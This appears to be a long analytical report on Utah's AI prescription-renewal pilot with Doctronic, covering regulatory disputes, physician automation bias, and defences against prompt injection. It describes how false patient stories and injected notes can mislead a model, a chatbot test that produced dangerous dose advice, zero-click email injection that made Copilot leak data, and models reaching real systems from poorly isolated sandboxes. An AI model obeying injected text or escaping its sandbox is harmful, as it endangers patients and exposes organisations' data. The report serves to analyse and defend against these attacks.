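The board argued that each renewal, though it may look routine, is an occasion to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the medicine is still working. Without that reassessment, it said, patients can stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It dated the agreement to January 6, the day of the public announcement, but the parties had signed in October and, according to Becker's,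 the programme had started in December.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. It described the board's role as advisory and suggested that the members had sidestepped the purpose of Utah's open-meetings law by writing outside a public meeting. It mainly argued that suspension was unnecessary because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal.

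That is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a much weaker one to the board's broader objection, because the later phases are meant to let renewals go out before a physician has seen them. The letter also cited the medical questions the AI must ask in every phase. But the board was concerned about whether those questions can replace a clinician's reassessment, and the state was running the pilot partly to find out.

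The board did not get the suspension it sought, but the state has formed a working group with it and now presents new clinical proposals to that group before approving them. In its May memorandum, about two weeks after the letters, the office responded to specific concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards, including the one about flecainide. The slides for the board list further "pilot enhancements", including better access to health records and outside checks on Doctronic's data. The FAQ's list of contract changes does not mention these, so it is unclear whether they have become binding.

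### Legal status at the end of 2026

In July, KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, that Utah had waived the requirements, and that the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled no plans to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the pilot also depends on the agency choosing not to intervene, rather than on its approval.

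The agreement preserves injured patients' right to sue. But in May the office found that Doctronic's terms of service claimed the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the limit for the pilot's renewals. According to Becker's, Doctronic had already obtained malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician.

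The pilot was still in Phase 1 in about August 2026, according to a Fierce Healthcare article that appears to be the last public report on its phase. There appears to be no public announcement that any group of medicines has since moved to Phase 2. The article describes Phase 2 as a check on 10 percent of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every Phase 2 decision and leaves sampling to Phase 3.

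The agreement's original 12-month term began on October 24, 2025, when the last party signed, and ended in late October 2026. Doctronic could request an extension of up to 12 months, and the office had to decide before the term ended. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of that decision. On November 25, the office's FAQ still listed Doctronic among the prescription pilots, but it gave October 2026 as the end of the term and described any continuation as a decision the office would have to make.

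If the office granted an extension, the pilot has probably continued in Phase 1 or moved some medicines into Phase 2. If not, Doctronic's AI has lost its permission to authorise renewals in Utah, although the company's physicians could presumably still write them under ordinary telehealth rules.

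## How much does that separation reduce the risk?

Running renewals on a separate system makes it much harder for a deceived model to cause a bad prescription, such as by getting the system to send a pharmacy an order for the wrong dose. It does little about unsafe text, which causes harm when someone believes it, for example when a user follows the chatbot's bad advice or a physician trusts a false note.

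Pavelle's reply to Mindgard was mainly about actions. He told MedCity News that the unsafe text "doesn't authorize a prescription". That is a good argument if the software that sends orders relies on its own records rather than the model's statements. But a user can act on bad advice without a new prescription. The lisinopril patient could take four of her 10 mg tablets a day on a chatbot's advice. Utah's pilot doesn't change that risk, because she can still use the public chatbot. Even the pilot system could advise her to take 40 mg while correctly renewing the prescription for 10 mg, although the label on the bottle would contradict this advice.

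### Five cases

A fixed check protects against a deceptive conversation only if its inputs come from outside that conversation. Pharmacy records can supply the drug and dose, but often only the patient can report symptoms, side effects or a pregnancy.

If someone convinces the pilot system's model that he should have OxyContin, a controlled drug that is not in the formulary, a program that compares each order with the formulary will still reject the order. Lying about the drug's name would not help, because the pharmacy would then receive an order for a different drug. Pavelle's argument is strongest here, provided that ordinary software makes the comparison.

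The same check would stop an order for a non-controlled medicine that is not on the list, however persuasive the patient's story is and even if she has a real prescription for it. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the pilot excludes injectable drugs, for example.

A higher dose of a listed drug is harder to stop, because the result depends on which database the software checks. Pavelle told MedCity News that dosage checks use "external clinical databases", and the article says drug interaction checks use First Databank, a commercial drug reference. A general reference would not flag 40 mg of lisinopril, because it is a normal dose. Only the patient's record in Surescripts shows that she takes 10 mg, and that record may be missing or out of date.

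Blocking the higher dose may not stop the patient from getting it, either. Under the agreement, a request to change treatment should go to a physician, who can lawfully prescribe 40 mg. The patient can then repeat her false story, and whether she gets the higher dose depends on what the physician reads and asks.

The fixed check is weakest when a listed drug has become unsafe for the patient. If she does not mention a new pregnancy, the drug and dose still match her record. The same is true if she has started a potassium supplement, which taken with lisinopril can raise potassium to dangerous levels.

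She may have forgotten the supplement, or not yet know that she is pregnant. The American College of Physicians (2026), in a letter to Utah's medical board, shared the board's concern that a renewal may require a fresh clinical assessment. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that physicians also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other preventive care, so an automatic renewal can remove a chance for someone to notice the problem.

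The last case is a false note that reaches a physician, as in Mindgard's OxyContin test. The note may persuade the physician to prescribe the drug, and a check on the AI's orders would not help because the physician places the order. The main protection is the physician's own judgment, except for the controlled drugs that Doctronic says it never prescribes. Keeping the pilot system separate does not reduce this risk, because the note goes from the public chatbot to Doctronic's physicians without passing through the pilot.

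### A worked example

There are no public figures for how often attacks on the pilot system succeed, so this example uses invented numbers to show how the safeguards combine.

Suppose people make 1,000 hostile attempts to get an improper renewal, and 500 of them mislead the model. The fixed checks stop 475 of those, leaving 25. If a physician reviews every renewal beforehand and catches 80 percent of the improper ones, the system issues five:

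1,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 5

The same 25 renewals have very different results under the agreement's other two arrangements for review, even if physicians remain just as good at spotting problems:

| When physicians review renewals | Improper renewals issued | Found afterwards | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, beforehand | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All of them, afterwards | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| A 10 percent sample, afterwards | 25 | about 2 | about 23 |

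Replacing prior review with a later sample therefore increases improper renewals fivefold, even though neither the model nor the fixed checks have become worse.

Reviewing a sample can still alert Doctronic to the problem. Each improper renewal has an 8 percent chance of discovery (10 percent of 80 percent), so the chance of finding at least one of the 25 is 1 − 0.92²⁵, or about 88 percent. With a 5 percent sample, which the agreement also permits, it is about 64 percent. Finding one might lead Doctronic to search for similar cases and fix the weakness, but some patients would already have taken the medicine.

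The example's 5 percent pass rate is also an average across attacks with very different pass rates. Suppose that 475 of the 500 attempts that misled the model were requests for controlled drugs, unlisted drugs or higher doses, and that the other 25 involved lies about symptoms. The fixed checks would then have stopped all 475 and none of the 25. If all the attackers learned this and lied about symptoms, 500 improper renewals would pass the checks instead of 25. If physicians reviewed renewals before they were issued and caught 80 percent of the improper ones, 100 would still get through. If reviewers instead checked a 10 percent sample afterwards, the system would issue all 500 and the reviewers would find about 40.

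An operator could accurately report that its fixed checks stop 95 percent of the deceptions that fool the model, but that figure would barely help predict whether the checks would stop the next attacker who lies about her symptoms.

The pilot probably receives far fewer attacks than the public chatbot because patients must verify their identities. This identity check may reduce the risk as much as any improvement to the model, but it doesn't protect against an honest patient's mistake.

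### Is the physician an independent check?

The calculation assumes that physicians catch 80 percent of the improper renewals that the model misses. That rate is probably too high for these attacks. They get past the model because the story is plausible and nothing on record contradicts it, which also makes them harder for a person to catch. If the physician reads the model's summary instead of speaking to the patient, one false statement can mislead both the model and the physician.

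It is not entirely clear what Doctronic's reviewers see. The Utah results reported by TechTarget show how often physicians agreed that a renewal was appropriate "based on the AI's gathered information". Thomas Savage, a Doctronic physician, told MedCity News that he and his colleagues closely review the outputs of every patient interaction. If they read the whole conversation, they might notice that a patient changed her answer after learning that her first one would delay her medicine. A summary that gave only her final answer would not show the change.

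Several recent trials have measured how wrong AI advice affects physicians. In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan randomly divided 44 physicians into two groups in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

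The physicians who received only sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those whose advice was flawed in three of six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those fell by about 37 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants did so.

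Advice is more persuasive when evidence seems to support it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its citations. Seeing the AI's answers raised overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

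These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. The result is still worrying because an attacker can supply the apparent support, as in Mindgard's test, where invented guidance gave the chatbot an apparent reason for the dangerous dose. Chanda and colleagues' physicians resisted only 35 percent of wrong answers that seemed to have support. If physicians in the worked example caught improper renewals at that rate, the system would issue about 16 of them instead of five. The tasks are too different for this to be a forecast, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed 80 percent catch rate.

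Speaking to the patient may help a physician, though the evidence is inconclusive. In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro's *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), 13 family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in an adjusted 55.8 percent of cases if they could see it and 38.8 percent if they could not. Physicians therefore often made the same mistake on these difficult cases without any influence from the AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and at least one of the researchers was affiliated with a company that makes the tool.

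In all three studies, physicians could check the wrong advice against accurate information about the case. In a deceptive renewal, the case information itself is wrong, so a reviewer is less likely to notice the problem. But renewing a long-standing prescription is usually simpler than diagnosing a difficult illness, and a reviewer who can see the pharmacy record has one source that the patient did not write.

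*For the record*, a review of AI systems that draft clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. It also warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. A physician who is very good at correcting drafts can therefore still miss an unmentioned pregnancy.

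General scepticism about AI does not seem to solve the problem. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug, and most physicians gave those patients more doses regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the correct ones.

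Specific warnings may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians considered six cases, three of them with flawed advice from ChatGPT. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a coloured rating of each recommendation, averaged from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In a deceptive renewal, however, the ratings would be much less useful if the other models read the same false history. Showing the physician the original photograph and pharmacy record before the AI's recommendation, or having someone ask the patient the most important questions again, would probably help more.

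Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, warned Utah's AI office that pressure to work quickly could reduce physician supervision to "rubber-stamp approval". The pilot's early results give some reason to think this has not happened yet, since physicians wanted more information in 9 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. But the pilot was small and under close public attention. Reviewers who handle many more cases, nearly all of them harmless, may find it harder to stay alert.

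### Who would want to deceive the system?

Pavelle conceded to MedCity News that "you never know" whether people might seek improper doses of drugs on the formulary, but he doubted that there was "a large black market for statins", the common cholesterol-lowering drugs. His point is reasonable for people who want drugs to resell, because the pilot excludes opioids and other controlled drugs, as well as injectable drugs, including the popular weight-loss injections. They would also have to verify their identity and already have a prescription, and the medicine would be cheap and probably available from an ordinary telehealth service.

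The list has included some drugs that people may want to misuse, though. The butalbital medicine that the state later removed can cause dependence, and some people with eating disorders misuse diuretics such as chlorthalidone to lose weight.

A much more common motive is probably to avoid trouble. A patient who has run out of tablets may know that mentioning a swollen lip will lead to a delay, a blood test or a bill for an appointment, so she says she feels fine and gets her renewal. She would not think of herself as an attacker, and a filter designed to recognise jailbreaks is unlikely to stop her.

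Patients also conceal things from human doctors, so the AI does not cause all of this risk. It adds risk to ordinary renewals only if patients deceive it more often than they deceive doctors, or if it misses problems a clinic would have caught. The pilot's published results do not measure either.

Some people might attack for other reasons. An abusive partner with access to a patient's phone could answer questions on her behalf and cause serious harm, but this would require considerable access to her life. A prankster might want an embarrassing screenshot, which would mainly damage Doctronic's reputation.

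Deliberate attacks on the pilot system are therefore likely to be rare, and false or incomplete answers from ordinary patients much more common. The person endangered by a false answer is usually the patient who gave it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

An operator can reduce some of the remaining risk through the design of the whole system. Like David C, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)* recommends safeguards outside the model, because it conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past the ones inside.

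Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a strict rule for this. Once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to follow the rule at least partly:

- **Action selector:** the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and does not see the results.
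- **Plan, then execute:** the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data, so the data cannot add a new action.
- **Map and reduce:** separate copies of a model each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which another component then combines.
- **Two models:** one model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them.
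- **Code, then execute:** the model writes a program that specifies every step, including when to call a quarantined model, and the software then runs it.
- **Context minimisation:** the product deletes the user's message once it has served its purpose, so it cannot influence later replies.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) developed the "code, then execute" approach in a system called CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the approach with an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. The model first writes a program that reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the result, and emails it to a named address. A malicious calendar entry cannot change the address or make the assistant send a second email, but it can still change the contents of the first.

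The same limit would apply to a renewal. A hidden instruction in a clinic letter could not make a well-designed system order a different drug, but it might make the quarantined model report that the patient has no side effects.

CaMeL also assumes that the user is trustworthy and outside data is not, but a patient seeking a renewal may supply the false text herself. A renewal service should therefore not let her request determine the plan. The steps are nearly the same for every patient, so the operator can write them in advance. The software could fetch the drug and dose from pharmacy records, and a quarantined model could turn the patient's answers into fixed fields such as "pregnant: yes, no or unsure". An ordinary program would then apply the rules. The false claim that her doctor had agreed to 40 mg would not change the dose. At most, it would set a field showing that she wanted a change,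 and the program would send her case to a physician.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar medical example, in which a chatbot passes a patient's symptoms to a doctor and then presents the doctor's answer. Deleting the patient's messages prevents her from distorting that answer, but she can still distort the summary that the doctor reads. They argue that restricting the summary to fixed fields leaves no room for injected instructions. A field can still contain a lie, though, because "Pregnant: no" is a valid entry whether or not it is true.

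Fixed fields can also put patients at risk. A patient who says that her tongue "felt funny after lunch" might be describing the start of a dangerous reaction, and a form without a suitable field could lose that information. The operator could send unclear answers to a person, but that would increase escalations and slow renewals.

Tests suggest that these designs can be very secure, though they often make agents less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus (2026)* describes an agent that labels every piece of data and carries the label through each later calculation. The paper's theorems concern how untrusted data can influence other results, not whether the data is true. On a set of simulated banking tasks, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It was about as useful as CaMeL without policy checks, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's usefulness.

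In many earlier systems, once an agent reads untrusted data, the software may block much of what it does afterwards. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) is meant to reduce this blocking. A temporary branch of the agent reads the data and returns only an answer in a restricted form, so that the main agent can continue. APPA achieved between 64.2 and 91 percent utility, and the researchers observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected trials. The true success rate of those attacks could still be as high as about 0.2 percent, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

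None of these tests involved prescriptions. Separation would probably interfere less with renewals than with a general office assistant's work, because a renewal service has to do only a few things. Unnecessary refusals would still matter. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the state's role, accepts that delays in renewing prescriptions can leave patients without medicine they need. A system that refused every uncertain case would be hard to deceive, but it could leave a patient with high blood pressure untreated.

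Doctronic may already use this kind of design, but it has not said whether the model that reads a patient's messages can also choose or alter the order.

### What happens if the programme grows?

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar, is less concerned about the current list of medicines than about what may follow. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports her view that most of the 190 or so drugs are low risk. But she warns of "scope creep", in which people approve one use of AI and soon find that it has a much larger role in healthcare than they intended. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, she also argues that once an AI system is accepted, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the same scrutiny.

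Utah has already allowed another company, Legion Health, to use AI to renew some psychiatric medicines, and Doctronic has held talks about operating in Arizona and Wyoming. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that other prescriptions, including those for strep throat, could also be low risk. Utah has since begun its care pathway pilots, which go beyond renewals.

The state set stricter standards for the care pathway pilots than for Doctronic's pilot, and its known changes to Doctronic's agreement made the rules more cautious. The growth so far is therefore not quite as unexamined as Mello fears. Her warning is still useful, because safeguards that work for renewals may not work for the next use.

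Adding patients or states would mostly multiply the existing risk, but starting new treatments would change the kind of risk. When the lisinopril patient renews her prescription, the software can compare the order with an earlier one from a human clinician. A patient with a sore throat has no earlier prescription for this illness. The software could still limit the choice of antibiotic and the dose, but the decision to prescribe would depend largely on what the patient typed. Requiring a laboratory result from a throat swab would restore an outside check, but would lose some of the convenience that makes AI prescribing attractive.

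## Are restricted deployments elsewhere safe from prompt-based attacks?

No single restriction protects a deployment from every prompt-based attack. An operator can limit who may use a system, what it may read, or what it may do. For example, a renewal service might accept only patients who have proved their identity, read only pharmacy records, or send only orders that match an existing prescription. Each limit blocks some attacks and leaves others open:

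| Restriction | Attacks it stops | Attacks it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Jailbreaks by strangers, and endless anonymous retries | Deception by an approved user, use of a stolen account, and indirect injection |
| What it may read | Indirect injection through the excluded sources | Anything the user types, and false or hostile text in the remaining sources |
| What it may do | Forbidden actions, even after an attacker has fooled the model | Misuse of permitted actions, and harm from words alone |

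### Approved users and weaker refusals

In cybersecurity, a restricted AI system often has weaker guardrails than a public one. A criminal might ask a model to write code that exploits a software flaw, but so might a company's own tester who wants to check that a repair works. The wording of the request doesn't show which of them is asking. Models that refuse all such requests frustrate defenders, many of whom had met high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Developers have therefore begun to decide which requests to allow based partly on who the user is.

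OpenAI does this through a programme called Daybreak, which it split into two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general-purpose model without the usual filters around it. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained for security work and to refuse less often.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 percent of the requests with the public filters and 2.0 percent in Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specially trained version in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. Removing the filters in Daybreak Blue made almost no difference on this test because the model's trained refusals still applied. Further training removed most of those refusals in GPT-5.6-Cyber.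 The test covered only sensitive requests, so Daybreak Blue may help much more with routine defensive work.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model the company judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially reserved Astra's most advanced cyber uses for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue. The company also trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users OpenAI had flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

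In November, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber to some Daybreak Red customers. Riley, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. How readily an OpenAI model refuses therefore depends partly on what the company believes about the user.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction without training a separate model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released on September 1, 2026, have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is the public version and has extra safeguards, including cyber filters that follow the two-stage design of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests these filters flag.

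Mythos is the same model with some of these safeguards relaxed for approved users. At launch, Anthropic relaxed them for the life sciences and planned to add cybersecurity "in the near future". eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that access was limited to certain American organisations.

Fable's cyber filters did well in outside tests. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking them and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, the testers did get one by combining innocent-looking material from Fable with work by a less capable model. These results don't apply to approved users for whom Anthropic has relaxed the filters.

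Vetting users also doesn't fix the model's own weaknesses. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. Because vetting doesn't verify each claim a tester makes, an approved tester could falsely claim that a client had agreed to an attack, much as the lisinopril patient could falsely claim that her doctor had agreed to a higher dose.

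Such deployments therefore rely heavily on vetting and monitoring. OpenAI lists identity checks, account security, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations among its controls for Daybreak. Since September 1, it has required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. Account security is especially important here because anyone who takes over an approved account faces weaker refusals than the public does. There are many accounts to protect, since OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*).

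There are still good reasons to offer vetted access. Some researchers complain that even Daybreak Blue is too restrictive and puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models stripped of their guardrails. Approved users have also done useful work. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the European Union's cybersecurity agency used the company's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used by EU institutions, and all four now have fixes. But restricting access only limits who can use a model, and the model itself may be easier to misuse.

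An ordinary private tool can also end up with fewer guardrails than a free public chatbot by accident. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 plainly harmful requests with the production filters turned off. The model responded harmlessly 94.67 percent of the time without a system prompt and 99.53 percent of the time with the system prompt from Anthropic's public chatbot. Harmful responses were about 11 times as common without the prompt. A company that connects its own product directly to a model has to write comparable instructions itself, and requiring employees to log in does not replace them.

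### A private assistant that reads outside email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace AI assistant that can draw on an employee's emails and documents to answer questions. A stranger who can't log in to a company's Copilot can still email an employee, and Copilot may later process that email while helping with something else.

In 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that this let outsiders attack Copilot through indirect prompt injection. The flaw, called EchoLeak, allowed an attacker to make Copilot disclose confidential information without the employee clicking on anything. Restricting who could use Copilot offered no protection because the attacker did not need to be a user.

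Vulnerability databases give EchoLeak different severity scores. On the standard 0-to-10 scale, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it at 9.3, or "critical". Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the US National Vulnerability Database's score of 7.5, or "high". The lower score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no ability to alter data or interrupt the service. Even at 7.5, the flaw was serious for a product that can read a company's internal documents.

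Microsoft has since fixed the vulnerability, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could fix it centrally. In a June 2025 assessment, the US government listed no known exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

After the repair, the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, announced three more flaws in Copilot on December 3, 2026, under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that each could let an outsider email an employee and, through Copilot, steal emails, financial information and other data the employee could access. The employee did not have to open the email or approve anything, but Copilot did have to process it during a normal request. Microsoft's existing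 protections against this kind of attack failed to stop it.

Microsoft patched one of the flaws, which has a severity rating of 8.6, in September. It patched the other two in November, and they had no public rating when the article appeared. Cato knew of no affected customers. The researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products and benefits from such complaints, but Microsoft's patches are good evidence that the flaws were real.

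The three flaws used separate routes for getting data out, so closing one would have left the others open. New features may also add new routes, even if the developer repairs every flaw that researchers report. David C's advice to assume that injection will sometimes succeed is therefore useful for private systems as well as public ones.

Microsoft could block this route by preventing Copilot from processing email from outside the company. But the assistant would then be far less useful, because much of an employee's work arrives in those emails. Limiting what a system can read is most practical when it can do its job with a few trusted sources. Otherwise, the operator needs a design that keeps untrusted text from influencing consequential actions.

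Security tools restricted to vetted users can still be attacked through prompts. An approved Daybreak user may ask a model to analyse malware, and the malware could contain instructions aimed at the model. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside test of these attacks, known as indirect prompt injection, and OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust against them than its predecessor. These improvements come from the models and their safeguards, not from checking users' identities.

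### Limits on what the model can do

A limit on a model's actions can work regardless of who wrote the hostile text or how persuasive it is. Anthropic relies partly on such a limit in Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan software for flaws and suggest repairs. Direct access to Mythos requires vetting, but all of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Claude Security. This broader access is easier to justify because the product does a narrow job and a person reviews the suggested repairs.

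The limit does not guarantee that the permitted work is correct. If hostile text in a program persuaded the model that a dangerous flaw was harmless, the product could leave that flaw out of its suggestions without doing anything forbidden. A human reviewer could easily miss the omission.

A technical sandbox limits a model's actions more broadly. In 2026, AI developers, including OpenAI, disclosed that models had reached real systems from test environments that did not isolate them properly. Isolation depends on how the sandbox is configured, so an operator can't assume a system is isolated just because its design includes one.

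The ReLeak flaw rated 8.6 involved a similar failure in a commercial product. Copilot can run small programs in a sandbox that Microsoft meant to isolate from outside networks, but the researchers found that confidential data could still get out. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to keep security work away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to test their sandboxes' boundaries regularly.

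### When a chatbot's words have legal effect

Even if a deployment perfectly limits a chatbot's actions, what the chatbot says can still cause problems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its public chatbot had told a customer.

Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply afterwards for a reduced bereavement fare. This was wrong, because Air Canada did not give the reduction for completed travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Moffatt relied on the answer, and the airline later refused his claim.

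Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot, and the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the site was less reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on to their detriment) and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

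The loss came from a customer's decision to trust something the chatbot wrote. The chatbot did not issue a ticket, change a fare or send a refund, so a fixed check on any of those actions would not have prevented the loss.

The case supports only limited conclusions because nobody had attacked the chatbot, and the result depended on Moffatt's honest and reasonable reliance. A person who deliberately tricked a chatbot into promising a discount would find it much harder to show that he reasonably believed the promise. Someone who innocently received a false answer because a third party had tampered with the conversation would have a stronger claim. The decision also doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and many companies try to limit their liability through their terms of service.

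### What carries over to prescriptions

Utah's pilot limits its users by requiring a verified identity, but it vets them for a different purpose than Daybreak, which tries to establish that someone does legitimate security work. The pilot checks who the patient is and whether she has a prescription, which doesn't show whether she will be honest about a swollen lip. The threat of losing access may deter a security professional from abusing a model. But threatening to take away a patient's blood-pressure medicine would be a poor way to get honest answers, and taking it away could hurt her.

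There is also no public sign that Doctronic gives verified patients weaker refusals, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for approved professionals. The pilot does give them access to a system that can renew a prescription, which the public chatbot does not. In both cases, the operator grants extra power because it trusts its checks on the user, so a stolen verified account is more dangerous than an anonymous one.

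Doctronic could adopt some of Daybreak's account security measures, since proof of identity at sign-up does not show who is using the phone a month later. It probably could not adopt the hardware keys, because many people who need blood-pressure medicine would struggle to get and use one, and some would go without a renewal.

EchoLeak's lesson applies less directly here because the pilot's model appears to receive little besides the patient's photograph, her answers and the Surescripts record. A stranger can email an office worker but has no equally simple way to get text into the model's input.

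This advantage could shrink as the pilot improves in other ways. Utah officials want the AI to have better access to health records, which would fill gaps in the Surescripts record. But full records can also contain letters, notes and messages from many people, any of which could be wrong or hostile. The additional information might well prevent more harm than it causes, but Doctronic would have to treat every record as untrusted text.

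The likely harm would differ too. Copilot is a tempting target because it can search everything an employee is allowed to see. A renewal requires only one patient's information, so if ordinary software keeps the model from fetching other patients' records, an attack should expose little beyond that patient's own. The larger danger is probably a false statement that makes an unsafe renewal look safe.

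Limits on what the model can do transfer best to a live prescription renewal service, because such a service has only a few legitimate actions to check. Full isolation is impossible there, since the service has to send orders to real pharmacies.

*Moffatt* matters for the pilot as well as the public chatbot. Suppose the pilot's AI tells the lisinopril patient that her renewal is on its way when the software has blocked the order. The fixed check has kept an unsafe prescription from reaching a pharmacy, but if she believes the message and waits, she may run out of tablets.

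## What test would show whether the pilot system resists attack?

Mindgard attacked the public chatbot, so its audit does not show how the pilot system would respond. Pavelle told MedCity News that the pilot would reject similar prompts, but Mindgard could not check this or confirm that a separate version existed. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Utah patients use a website Doctronic built for the refill programme. Two websites can send messages to the same model, so the separate website does not show that the pilot uses a different one.

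As of December 2026, no published independent test appears to measure how well the pilot system resists attack. The closest candidate is the red teaming report that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy mentioned in its update on the pilot, but the testers may have attacked the public chatbot rather than the pilot system.

### Why agreement with physicians is the wrong measure

Most of the published evidence on the pilot is about how often physicians agree with the AI. In the five-month results TechTarget reported, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommended renewals. This figure would barely change even if the system failed against every attacker.

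Suppose 1,000 people ask for renewals and two of them are trying to deceive the system. If both deceive the AI but the reviewing physicians object each time, the agreement rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. If both deceive the physicians as well, their cases count as agreement and the rate doesn't fall.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) told the chair of Utah's medical board that agreement rates do not, "standing alone", establish that the tool is safe for independent use. That objection applies even when patients are honest, and it is stronger for attacks.

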